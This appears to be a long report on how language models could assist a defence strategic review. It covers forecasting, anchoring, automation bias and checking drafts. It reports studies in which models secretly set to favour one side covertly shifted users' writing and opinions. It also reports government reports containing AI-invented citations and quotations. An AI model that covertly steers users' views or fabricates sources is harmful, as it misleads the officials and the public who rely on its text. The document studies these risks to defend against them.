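McMahon, an American intelligence analyst who wrote the paper during a fellowship at Harvard, asks what an AI tool would have to do to meet two of Directive 203's standards. To separate information from judgment, it would need to cite its sources, mark exact quotations and describe facts in neutral terms. If a surveillance team reports that a man drove through stop lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street, the tool should report those details before suggesting that he was trying to evade surveillance. If a later report shows that somebody else was driving, the tool should change its conclusion.

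To analyse alternatives properly, the tool would also have to explain why each one was less convincing and whether the weakness lay in its evidence, assumptions or reasoning. McMahon chose these two standards because they would be easy to test with a simple tool and sample documents, but reports no results. The case for using models in structured techniques therefore depends on what people find difficult and how models perform in related work.

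Suggesting explanations is probably the most promising use of a model. In the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, models that could reject the listed options often proposed a reasonable one that the researchers had left out. A model might likewise suggest that the neighbour is enlarging its base to receive an ally's ships. However, Lucau and Voicu found that models invent plausible motives when they lack local knowledge, so the team should investigate each suggestion. Officials should also write their own list first to avoid anchoring on the model's.

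Filling in the grid is riskier. People do it inconsistently, and this seems to make their conclusions less accurate, though the numbers are tiny. In the British trial, four of the five analysts who were consistent in scoring the evidence chose the right tribe, compared with nine of the 29 who weren't. Dhami and colleagues suggest that software could help by reducing the mental effort. But while a spreadsheet always adds up a column the same way, a language model may score the same cell differently each time it runs.

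A team can run the model several times and have a person check any cell whose score changes, as the developers of the sorting tool CAT suggest for doubtful tags. The prompt should define "consistent" and say which items count towards the ranking, or the model may mix Heuer's method with versions like the one in the ministry's handbook. Officials can ask for a reason for each score, but the reason is also generated text and may not describe how the model reached that score.

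Checking a draft against the standards looks easier, and the CIA plans to have its AI assistants do this. Artner and colleagues found that few of the papers they read consistently described how reliable their sources were, and that CIA papers did not consistently state how confident the analysts were. A model could flag a missing statement of confidence, or the word "likely" attached to a probability of 40%.

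A language model would be less reliable at judging whether a required passage serves its purpose. One of the National Intelligence Council's papers contained a box of alternative scenarios, but none directly contradicted the main judgment, even though that judgment carried only low to moderate confidence. The paper would have passed a check for alternatives, but a reader who knew the subject might have asked why the most worrying one was missing.

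Artner and colleagues warn that structured techniques are unlikely to help if they become box-checking exercises. A language model could turn a premortem into one by listing fifty reasons why a plan might fail. Some of the reasons may be new to the team, but part of the benefit comes from hearing a respected colleague admit to a doubt, and officials who only read the model's list will miss that.

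### Forecasting

The best evidence in favour of using AI for judgments about the future comes from forecasting, where researchers can compare each answer with what happened. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant to consult. People with either of two advanced assistants were about a quarter more accurate than those with a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts. The researchers had deliberately made one of the advanced assistants overconfident and inclined to ignore how often similar events had happened before. It still helped about as much as the other, so the gain can't have come entirely from the quality of the advice.

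Models have since become much better at forecasting on their own. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year earlier, they had led by 20 points.

A review team should consider using a good forecasting system for questions such as whether a rival will test a missile before next June or whether an ally's parliament will pass a defence budget. The system may do as well as a professional forecaster on these questions, and it can answer far more of them. Few officials have ever had their forecasts scored, so many may do worse than either.

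The main questions in a strategic review differ from those in forecasting contests, which are precise and have a deadline and an agreed way of settling the answer. Contest forecasters also learn from their scores within months. In a review question such as "Will Russia threaten NATO in the 2030s?", "threaten" has no agreed meaning, and nobody will be able to score the answer before ministers have spent the money. There are also few comparable cases for estimating how often such threats occur.

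Many of a review's questions also depend on what the government decides. For example, ministers want to know whether a larger navy would deter an attack. If they build the navy and no attack comes, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Even a model's excellent forecasting record therefore includes no scores on such questions.

A team that asks about each development separately can overestimate a strategy's chance of success, even if every forecast is good. If a strategy depends on five independent developments, each with an 80% chance, the chance that all five happen is only about 33% (0.8⁵).

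Forecasts are most useful in a review when the team turns part of a large question into smaller ones that later events will answer. In the naval base example, it could ask how likely it is that fuel deliveries will double within six months, that the neighbour will order more mines by the end of the year, or that work will start on a second base. Officials and a model can each give probabilities before seeing the other's. The answers will come while ministers can still change the order for minehunters, and will give the team its first record of whose estimates to trust, though they won't settle what the neighbour intends.

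## Writing the first draft

Once a review team has compared its explanations and options, a language model can produce a first draft of the review in a minute, leaving officials to edit it. Editing is usually easier than writing, but it involves different decisions.

Suppose an official asks a model for a chapter on mine warfare. The draft opens with the threat to a strait, has three pages on minehunters and one paragraph on sending ships another way, and recommends buying twelve new minehunters. The official corrects a date, tones down an adjective and reduces the number of vessels to ten. Each change is sensible, but the chapter is still about how many minehunters to buy. Without the draft, the official would have had to decide what the chapter was about, and might have begun with the cost of longer shipping routes.

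Editors mostly look for errors in what is written, so they are more likely to notice a wrong date than a missing option. The draft's headings also determine which questions the chapter answers, and the space given to each answer suggests how much it matters. When colleagues argue for higher or lower figures, they start from the ones in the draft.

Teams don't necessarily revisit these choices in later drafts. Barrons says the later drafts of Britain's 2025 defence review mostly improved the prose. His team had already held its expert panels, so it had probably made most of its decisions before writing the first draft. If a team asks a model for a draft before settling its own view, that draft could have much more influence.

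### The pull of a first number

Of the ways a first draft might affect its editors, psychologists know most about the influence of its figures. In an experiment published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number it showed, then asked for their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw a 10 and 45% among those who saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

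People can also anchor on a number they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate either 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or the same product written in ascending order. The median guess was 2,250 for the descending version and 512 for the ascending one, presumably because students multiplied the first few numbers and guessed from there. The right answer is 40,320.

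Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. Later psychologists proposed that considering a number brings to mind facts that fit it. Officials reading a draft that recommends spending 3.6% of GDP on defence might think of equipment shortages, while those reading one that recommends 2.6% might think of waste. Officials should push their estimates further from the draft's figure if the first explanation is right, and look for evidence against that figure if the second is. *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect* found support for insufficient adjustment, but Weber and Röseler (2025), in *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, consider the mechanism unsettled.

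Anchoring is among the more dependable findings in psychology. *Ok Google* notes that Many Labs 1, an international project that repeated well-known experiments, reproduced it. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* found it in every negotiation task and in every estimation task except the one about the distance from Lisbon to Moscow. Familiarity with the subject may not reduce the effect much. In *What have I just done?*, anchors influenced people's judgments of their own recent behaviour as much as their judgments of other people's.

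Experts are also susceptible. In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents in Arizona visit and value a house, after giving them information packs with different asking prices. Agents who saw a higher asking price gave higher valuations. In 2006, Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a nine chose longer sentences than those who rolled a three.

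If a team wants officials who resist anchors to do the editing, a test is unlikely to identify them. Weber and Röseler suspect that most experiments measure individual susceptibility to anchoring unreliably.

### The anchoring index

The anchoring index measures how far answers follow the anchor:

Anchoring index = (median answer after the high anchor − median answer after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

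An index of 0 means that the anchor made no difference, and 1 means that answers moved by as much as the anchor did. Suppose one group of officials edits a draft that proposes spending 2.6% of GDP on defence, and a similar group edits a draft that proposes 3.6%. The first group's median final figure is 2.9% and the second group's is 3.3%:

(3.3 − 2.9) ÷ (3.6 − 2.6) = 0.4

In a £3 trillion economy, the gap between the two medians is worth £12 billion a year. These figures are invented, but the index is close to the experimental results.

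| Judgment | Low and high anchors | Answers after each | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| African countries in the UN | 10% and 65% | 25% and 45% | 0.36 |
| Estate agents' valuation of a house | $65,900 and $83,900 | $67,811 and $75,190 | 0.41 |
| Legal professionals' sentence, in months | 3 and 9 | 5.3 and 7.8 | 0.42 |

(The estate agents' and legal professionals' answers are averages, not medians.)

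The index does not show which group is closer to the right answer. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman had a separate group give estimates without seeing an anchor. A review team could do the same with officials who have not seen a draft. If their median estimate were 3.0%, the low draft would have moved the median by 0.1 percentage points and the high draft by 0.3.

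Officials are sometimes right to adjust their estimates towards a figure in the draft. A number from a wheel contains no information, but a figure of 3.6% might come from a sound costing, which an official would be wrong to ignore. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), which tests models' own estimates, calculates separate indices for anchors from irrelevant and informative sources. A team could try this on officials by telling some of them that the draft's figure is a placeholder. If those officials follow it as closely as colleagues who believe it came from a costing, they are anchoring.

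The model's own figure may also be anchored, for example to last year's budget in the background papers. It is hard to generalize about how strongly models anchor. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) combined different models, instructions and questions into 2,430 versions of one anchoring test to show how such choices can lead researchers to different conclusions.

### Writing alongside a biased model

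Anchoring experiments mostly test numerical estimates, but a strategic review consists mostly of argument. The closest evidence on argument comes from experiments in which people write with a language model that favours one side.

This line of work began with *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided, and the rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side.

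People with the favourable model were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical model were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable model said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group.

What people wrote changed by about half a standard deviation, while their opinions in the survey changed by about a fifth of one. This gap could matter a great deal in a review, because ministers read the text. An official could sign off a chapter that goes further than her own opinion.

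Convenience explains only part of the effect. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help from the model and accepted only 11.5% whole. The fastest writers' text shifted most toward the model's view, although they may have been fast because they accepted suggestions. Text by people who spent four to six minutes on their few sentences also shifted. The model does not seem to have persuaded participants gradually, since the difference was there from the first sentence.

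Sterling Williams-Ceci and several of the same researchers published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The experiments tested the biased suggestions that Requarth describes and had 2,582 participants in total. The researchers preregistered both experiments, committing to a plan beforehand.

In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. One group wrote unaided. Another received suggestions of about 24 words at a time from GPT-3.5, set up to favour testing, and could accept them by pressing a key. A third read a list of the model's arguments before writing. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than the unaided group on a five-point scale, or about an eighth of the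 scale's range. Even the 30% or so who accepted no suggestions moved towards it. The list of arguments had a weaker effect.

In the second experiment, the researchers measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned conservative on some subjects and liberal on others. The opinions of people with AI help again moved towards the model's side, while those of the unaided group did not. Warning people about the bias did not help, either before the task or straight after it. About three-quarters of people with AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", as Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports.

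The experiments were not designed to show why people's opinions shifted. People may have changed their opinions to match what they had written, or inferred their opinions from their own text. They may also have had the model's arguments fresh in mind, but so did the people who read the list of arguments, and their opinions shifted less. Writing with the model therefore seems to have an effect beyond that of reading its arguments.

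A complete draft from a language model may influence the text of a chapter more than the opinions of the person editing it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) compared people's text with the AI suggestion they had seen. The text resembled the suggestion in wording, structure and tone, most strongly when people had received a full answer instead of an outline.

Warnings about AI error sometimes help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants judged whether patterns contained more dark or light cells, with help from a system that was wrong about one kind of pattern. The warning made little difference at first. People who received it got that kind wrong 32% of the time, compared with 35% for those who didn't. In the second phase, the error rates were 15% with the warning and 24% without it, compared with 6% for people who had never had the system's help. Participants could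 check a pattern by looking at it again, but no one can check the case for the death penalty or a larger navy that way.

People may also resist a bias they can see. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions and was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. Knowing that a machine wrote the text does not seem to make people resist it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages moved people's support for policies by almost 10 points out of 100, whether or not the messages were labeled as AI-written.

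A change in opinion might not change a decision. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to an AI adviser, a human adviser or nobody. Participants found the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human, but donations did not differ between the groups.

These experiments differ considerably from a strategic review. Participants in the co-writing studies were members of the public who wrote alone online for a few minutes, and nobody reviewed their essays. The researchers also made the models far more one-sided than an ordinary product. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported the assigned side. Defence officials usually know the subject and have colleagues who will challenge what they write. But they may also work from one draft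 for months, and Dolan notes that nobody knows whether repeated exposure increases the effect. Later reviewers could correct a slant, but if they receive the same draft, they will be exposed to the slant too.

### What editors leave in place

Models can also change an argument when nobody has biased them on purpose. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,501 British adults about political proposals. For each proposal, people rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a new paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the person's paragraph, and people had to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

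The writers edited only 23% of the paragraphs, and most of their edits were minor. They preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time. About 10,000 other people then rated both versions without knowing who had written them. The AI versions made the writers seem more confident, by 7.8 points out of 100, and more extreme, by 4.5 points. Writers whose own text had seemed least confident gained 18.3 points, while the most confident gained only 2.6.

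This narrowing is a particular problem for a review, which should make clear when a judgment rests on little evidence. A model could make "We think the neighbour may be preparing to close the strait, but we have one source" sound as firm as a judgment based on ten sources. The change may also affect readers. In a later experiment, when AI assistance greatly altered how writers came across, the AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 2.87 points further than the writers' own paragraphs did. There was no significant difference when the AI had altered little.

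Professionals seem to edit about as rarely. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 patients' questions in different ways, including writing from scratch and editing a draft by GPT-4o. They changed only 34 of the 144 drafts they could edit directly. One surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left in advice that they could do it after one because it was "not completely wrong". An official who would have written that a threat was five years away could leave "three to five years" in a draft for the same reason.

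The surgeons also made 39 deletions and only 14 additions, as one would expect if editors mainly react to what is on the page. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people who write with AI feel strongly in control even while accepting suggestions that introduce new topics and framings.

But other doctors, who did not know how each answer had been written, rated the edited drafts as more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm than the surgeons' unaided answers. The unaided answers were fairly easy to improve on, because they averaged only 90 characters, about one sentence, and officials drafting a chapter would presumably write more.

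Surgeons took an average of 52 seconds to write an answer themselves and 28 seconds when they worked from a draft. However, the drafts they edited took 50 seconds each, so nearly all of the saving came from drafts they left unchanged. If the same is true in a strategic review, a manager who expects a model to halve the drafting time is also expecting officials to accept most of its text unedited.

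Time pressure may make the problem worse. In the pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants moved their assessments towards an AI system's output and appeared to give it more weight when short of time. This is the closest evidence on professionals anchoring to AI output, but they were assessing medical images, not writing policy.

### Who should write first

The simplest remedy is for officials to write down their own judgment before they see the model's. Mor Naaman, a researcher on the co-writing experiments, told Science News that he does this so that he knows the original idea is his.

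*Borrowed or kept?* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a demanding version. Participants wrote essays on banning private cars from city centres or moving to a four-day week. One group had to submit a position and an outline before the software unlocked the AI. They then had to compare its points with theirs, record at least one disagreement and write the final text in their own words. A second group was told to use the AI's text with minimal changes, and a third had no AI.

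The group that wrote first kept 32% of the AI's content unaltered, compared with 73% in the second group. The instructions account for much of that gap, but the first group's essays were also better argued, scoring 0.78 points higher on a seven-point scale. Everyone then wrote another essay without AI. People who had adopted the AI's text scored 0.38 points lower than those who had never had it, while people who had written first did no worse. This matters in a review because officials have to defend a chapter in meetings where they can't consult the model.

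Writing first may not be enough without the comparison. Everyone in Röttger and colleagues' experiment had already written their own paragraph, but they still accepted most of the AI's text unchanged. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad before seeing an AI's answer. The researchers had given the AI a bias, and people changed their answers about 33% of the time when it disagreed with them. Liu and colleagues can't say which part of their procedure helped, but the required disagreement is easy to copy.

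An official's own first figure can also become an anchor, as the students' multiplication shows. Writing separately still helps, because five officials will probably have five different anchors instead of the one they would share if they all opened the same draft.

Another remedy is to ask for several drafts that argue for different conclusions. The nearest evidence comes from *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), in which people made a forecast, saw recommendations from one or two AI systems and then gave a final forecast. When people saw only a recommendation from a company's AI, they gave it 65% of the weight and their own initial forecast 35%. When they also saw a recommendation from a personal AI, they gave the company's AI 37%, the personal AI 28% and their own initial forecast still 35%.

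Suppose the same weights applied to defence spending. An official's own figure is 2.5% of GDP, one draft says 3.5% and an opposing draft says 2.0%:

One draft: (0.35 × 2.5) + (0.65 × 3.5) ≈ 3.2

Both drafts: (0.35 × 2.5) + (0.37 × 3.5) + (0.28 × 2.0) ≈ 2.7

The second draft brings the official's figure much closer to the original, but only because the two drafts shift it in opposite directions. If both drafts had given 3.5%, the official would still have ended up at about 3.2%. The weights are also imprecise, and the weight for the company's system alone could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 79%.

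Opposing drafts therefore need to start from different premises. Asking one model for several answers is a poor substitute, because *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* found that several estimates do not reliably remove a model's biases. For the mine warfare chapter, officials could ask for one draft in favour of minehunters, another in favour of rerouting ships and a third in favour of spending the money elsewhere. They should choose these positions themselves, or the model's output will again determine which options are considered.

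A third option is for officials to write the text and use the model only to edit it. Röttger and colleagues measured how much readers' impressions of a writer changed, on average across 20 scales, depending on what the model was given.

| What the model worked from | Average change, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A rating of agreement | 10.5 |
| Bullet points | 10.2 |
| A full paragraph to "improve" | 6.0 |
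| A full paragraph to "rewrite" | 4.8 |

Starting from a full paragraph roughly halved the change. Bullet points hardly helped, which is a problem because giving a model a list of points and asking for prose is a natural way to use one. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce how extreme the text seemed. Warning writers about the distortions did not make them edit more.

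Officials can best keep control of a review's structure and figures by using the model only for editing, since they then have to choose both before the model sees anything. This protects the wording of uncertain judgments less well. Officials can compare their draft with the edited version, checking phrases such as "may", "likely" and "we have one source", and restore any that the model has removed or strengthened. They should do this before the text goes to colleagues, who will see only the edited version.

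Writing first has the most direct evidence of the three remedies, provided that officials also have to compare their position with the model's. It takes little work for the parts of a review that matter most. Before opening the model, the official drafting the mine warfare chapter could write and save half a page with the main judgment, the options, and a figure with the reasons for it. If the finished chapter recommends something else, the official can then look for the evidence that justified the change.

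## Checking what the model wrote

Before a chapter goes to colleagues, somebody has to check its factual claims. A long chapter can contain several hundred, including dates, costs, numbers of ships and accounts of what respondents said. The Ministry of Defence leaves this checking to individual staff, so the accuracy of a chapter drafted with a model depends on how well they check it and how much time they have.

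### Why people miss a machine's errors

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two forms of automation bias, errors of commission and errors of omission. An official who accepts a draft's figure of 14 submarines for a rival navy, when the source gives 11, makes an error of commission. If a model's list of risks to a frigate programme leaves out the fact that only one factory makes an essential part, an official who looks no further makes an error of omission.

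Either error can occur without advanced software. Kahn and colleagues cite the UK Post Office, which found it easier to believe that hundreds of the sub-postmasters running its local branches were thieves than that its accounting system was faulty. The system's errors led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters.

People can also be wrong to overrule a machine. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

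People tend to check a system less when it is reliable. An official who has checked 100 claims without finding an error has some reason to spend less time on the next one. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that this complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. According to Kahn and colleagues, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera later found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

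Much of that research is about pilots and clinicians, who watch instruments or read test results. Officials checking a draft have another difficulty, because a false sentence from a language model usually reads as well as a true one.

### Experiments with aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in national security. The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or enemy. Participants gave an answer, usually received advice attributed to an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

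People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The predicted chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. The last figure is uncertain, since only 25 people answered both questions about AI correctly. Switching measures reliance, not error, because some people switched to a correct answer.

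Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the American army's officer academy. They compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier sample who had been to university. The comparison covers only the easier pictures, in which participants could see enough to work out the answer themselves.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
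| Trials in which people switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 143 | 20 |
| As a share of all those trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Predicted share of trials in which the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The two percentages for each group differ because they have different denominators. The lower one includes trials in which the AI gave correct advice, so nobody could make this mistake. About half the advice was wrong, so leaving out the trials with correct advice roughly doubles the rate. The higher figure comes from a statistical model that also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. It is the better guide to how often people make this mistake when a system gives wrong advice.

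Even that figure includes people whose first answer was wrong and matched the advice, so the advice could not have misled them. In the practice rounds, the public identified 52% of aircraft correctly and the cadets 77%. If their first answers in the real trials were equally accurate, the public abandoned a correct answer about 35% of the time when the AI contradicted it, and the cadets did so about 10% of the time.

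With only two possible answers, 52% is close to guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Some of the apparent automation bias among the public may therefore have been sensible. In the statistical model, practice scores did not predict the error, which counts against this explanation, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

The figures for algorithm aversion are much less useful. Kahn and colleagues report that the public rejected correct AI advice in 45.1% of trials and the cadets in 44.4%, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. But they counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it. Someone who had already given the right answer and kept it after the advice confirmed it therefore appears to have counted as rejecting the advice.

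The totals support this reading. The public's 718 cases of aversion amount to about 90% of the trials in which the advice was correct, and the cadets' 229 cases to about 89%. Cadets who could identify three-quarters of the aircraft unaided would have given the same answer as most of the correct advice before they saw it. The paper acknowledges that its measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in a first answer, so these figures are not good evidence that future officers distrust algorithms.

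The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, whether human or AI, as extensively tested as they did when it was described as still in testing. The public made almost no distinction between the two descriptions. A review team could apply this by telling officials how often the model has been wrong on similar work, if anyone has measured that.

The 8% and 18% figures are not reliable estimates of the share of errors that officials would miss in a draft. Participants had the picture and a guide to three features of an aircraft in front of them. An official checking a sentence about an ally's intentions may need to find the right page of a long report and decide whether it supports the sentence. The experiment also tested only errors of commission. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas most people checking a draft start by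 reading it.

### Trials with officials and analysts

Trials of real office work have mostly measured whether AI makes people faster or better, and less often how many of its errors they catch. The Central Bank of Ireland ran one of the most careful trials, reported in *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025). The bank randomly gave some of 143 staff a tool based on GPT-4o. Staff chose either to answer questions about an insurer's report or to analyse a large insurance dataset.

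On the report, people with AI scored an average of 2.21 out of 4, 17% higher than the 1.89 scored by those without it, and took 33 minutes instead of 50. Part of the gain in scores came from the tool's longer answers, because up to a third of the unaided group had answered some questions with little more than "yes" or "no" and received low marks. The AI group did worse on questions that required information from throughout the document, and much of the evidence in a strategic review is spread out in this way.

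On the dataset, people with AI scored 32.3 out of 40 and those without it scored 36.5, with no significant difference in time. The tool lowered scores even though many participants had chosen this task because they worked with data, and most had earned full marks on an easier test beforehand. A team should therefore have someone recalculate any important figure from the original data instead of reading through the model's working.

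Many participants said they had cross-checked the tool's answers against their own reading. In a follow-up survey, a third of those given AI said they had used its answers directly, and half said they had combined them with their own knowledge. Only 51 people replied to the survey, and staff who know they are in a trial may check more carefully than they would in their normal work.

*The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial closest to intelligence work. Twenty-nine German soldiers had 30 minutes to analyse 50 news articles about a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria, on which governments had published conflicting accounts. Fourteen used deepCOM, a tool that answers questions with references, summarises articles and labels names and places. The others had the same screen with an ordinary keyword search. Seven experienced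 analysts, who took nearly four hours on average, set the standard for marking the soldiers' work.

Soldiers with the AI tools scored 18.2 points and the others 11.5. The clearest gains were on questions with short factual answers, such as how many people had been injured. The trial found no significant difference on questions that called for an argument, but it was too small to rule one out. The soldiers with AI also gave probabilities closer to the experts', but they were no more confident in their judgments. One of the four researchers works for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company.

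Three soldiers had planned to use the automatic labels to find relevant articles but gave up, partly because the software had labelled people as places. Anyone can see that mistake, but a reader could easily miss a wrong casualty figure in a fluent summary. Nitzl and colleagues did not plant such errors to find out how many the soldiers would catch.

British departments have run much larger trials. The Department for Business and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026) evaluates an in-house language model that staff tested from December 2024 to March 2025. It covers the model's benefits and problems, and staff attitudes to it. The evaluation came out in September 2026, 18 months after the trial ended. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) explains that the department had by then developed Redbox into a substantially different tool called DBT Assist. A review team that waits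 for a published evaluation may find that it describes software no longer in use.

The same department also gave 1,000 staff Microsoft's Copilot. Most users saved time, especially on written work, but the department found no evidence that this made them more productive, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025). The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) covers 3,549 staff and uses surveys, statistical analysis and interviews. Surveys can show whether officials think their work has improved, but they can't reveal errors that the officials didn't notice.

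The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a model to summarise asylum interviews for the officials who decide claims, and it has checked some of the summaries for errors. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 45 of the 203 summaries checked, or 22%, failed. The Home Office has not published its marking form, so a failure could be anything from a missing date to a reversed meaning. Still, the department would not have this figure if it had only asked officials whether they liked the summaries.

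### Citations to sources that do not exist

A language model can invent a source and credit it to a real author or journal, as Horowitz and Kahn noted in 2023. Several governments have since published documents that contained such references.

In May 2025 the American government's Make America Healthy Again Commission, led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., released a report on children's health. A week later the news site NOTUS reported that at least seven of the studies the report cited did not exist. Its reporters had looked up the references and contacted the supposed authors. One of them, the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, said she had not written the paper listed under her name. The Washington Post found that some web addresses in the references contained a marker left by OpenAI's software. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and replaced the report with a corrected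 version, but said its substance had not changed.

Australia's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, became suspicious when he saw that the review credited a colleague with a book on a subject outside her field. He found other false references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October 2025 the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a GPT-4o tool. The recommendations stayed the same, and Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee.

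Within three months, news outlets reported false citations in two plans for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. In September 2025, the broadcaster CBC reported at least 15 in the province's Education Accord, a ten-year plan for schools. One was to a nonexistent film, and the same reference appears in a university's style guide as a made-up example. The government said it knew of a small number of possible errors and would update the online version. Nobody has confirmed that AI produced the false citations. In November, a local news site, The Independent, found false citations in a health staffing plan for which the province had paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million. Deloitte said it had used AI selectively to support a small number of citations, and stood by its recommendations.

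Outsiders found the problem in all four documents by looking up references or recognising a name. Anyone in the original teams could have done the same. Looking up 500 references at 30 seconds each takes just over four hours.

There is some reason to doubt the claim that the recommendations were unaffected. If a false source supported a recommendation, the team needed to find other evidence or reconsider the recommendation. If the source supported nothing, it is unclear why it was included.

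These cases probably reflect how often outsiders can check references more than how often models make mistakes. An invented paper is easy to expose, but someone who only confirms that a paper exists will not notice when it fails to support the sentence citing it. Outsiders are also less able to check a defence review, because the government keeps some of the underlying material secret. An error like Deloitte's invented quotation could stay in a classified annex for years.

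### A better model with a weaker check

Newer models make fewer errors, but a chapter will improve less than expected if people also check it less carefully. The number of errors left in a chapter is:

Errors left = claims × share that are wrong × (1 − share of errors caught)

Suppose a chapter contains 400 claims. With an older model, 3% are wrong and officials, who expect mistakes, catch 60% of them. With a better model, 1.5% are wrong, but officials have come to trust it and catch only 15% of them.

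| | Older model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 12 | 6 |
| Errors caught | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| Errors left | 4.8 | 5.1 |

The better model leaves slightly more errors in the finished chapter. However, these figures are invented, and experiments do not show how far checking declines as models improve. If officials still caught 60% of errors, the better model would leave 2.4. They would need to catch only 20% for it to leave as few errors as the older model. The calculation is therefore not a reason to choose a worse model.

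It does show why a team may not notice the problem. Officials find about seven errors per chapter with the older model and know to be careful. With the better model they find about one, and could easily conclude that it gets one claim in 400 wrong, when the true figure is six in 400.

A team can test how good its checking is by planting errors. Someone changes 20 correct claims in a copy of the chapter, keeps a list of the changes and gives the copy to a colleague to check. Suppose the colleague finds three of the planted errors and one genuine one. The catch rate is about 15%, so the chapter probably contained about seven genuine errors (1 ÷ 0.15), six of which are still there. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%, but even a rough result would show that finding one error is not reassuring. The planted errors should resemble those the model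 makes, such as a figure from the wrong year. Afterwards, the team should destroy the altered copy and correct the genuine errors in the original.

### Choosing how to check

Checking all 400 claims against their sources at five minutes each would take about 33 hours. Few teams have that long, so most have to decide which claims to check and how.

A random sample of claims helps to estimate how many errors there are, but a sample of 60 will contain only 15% of them on average. A random sample of the responses can miss rare arguments for the same reason.

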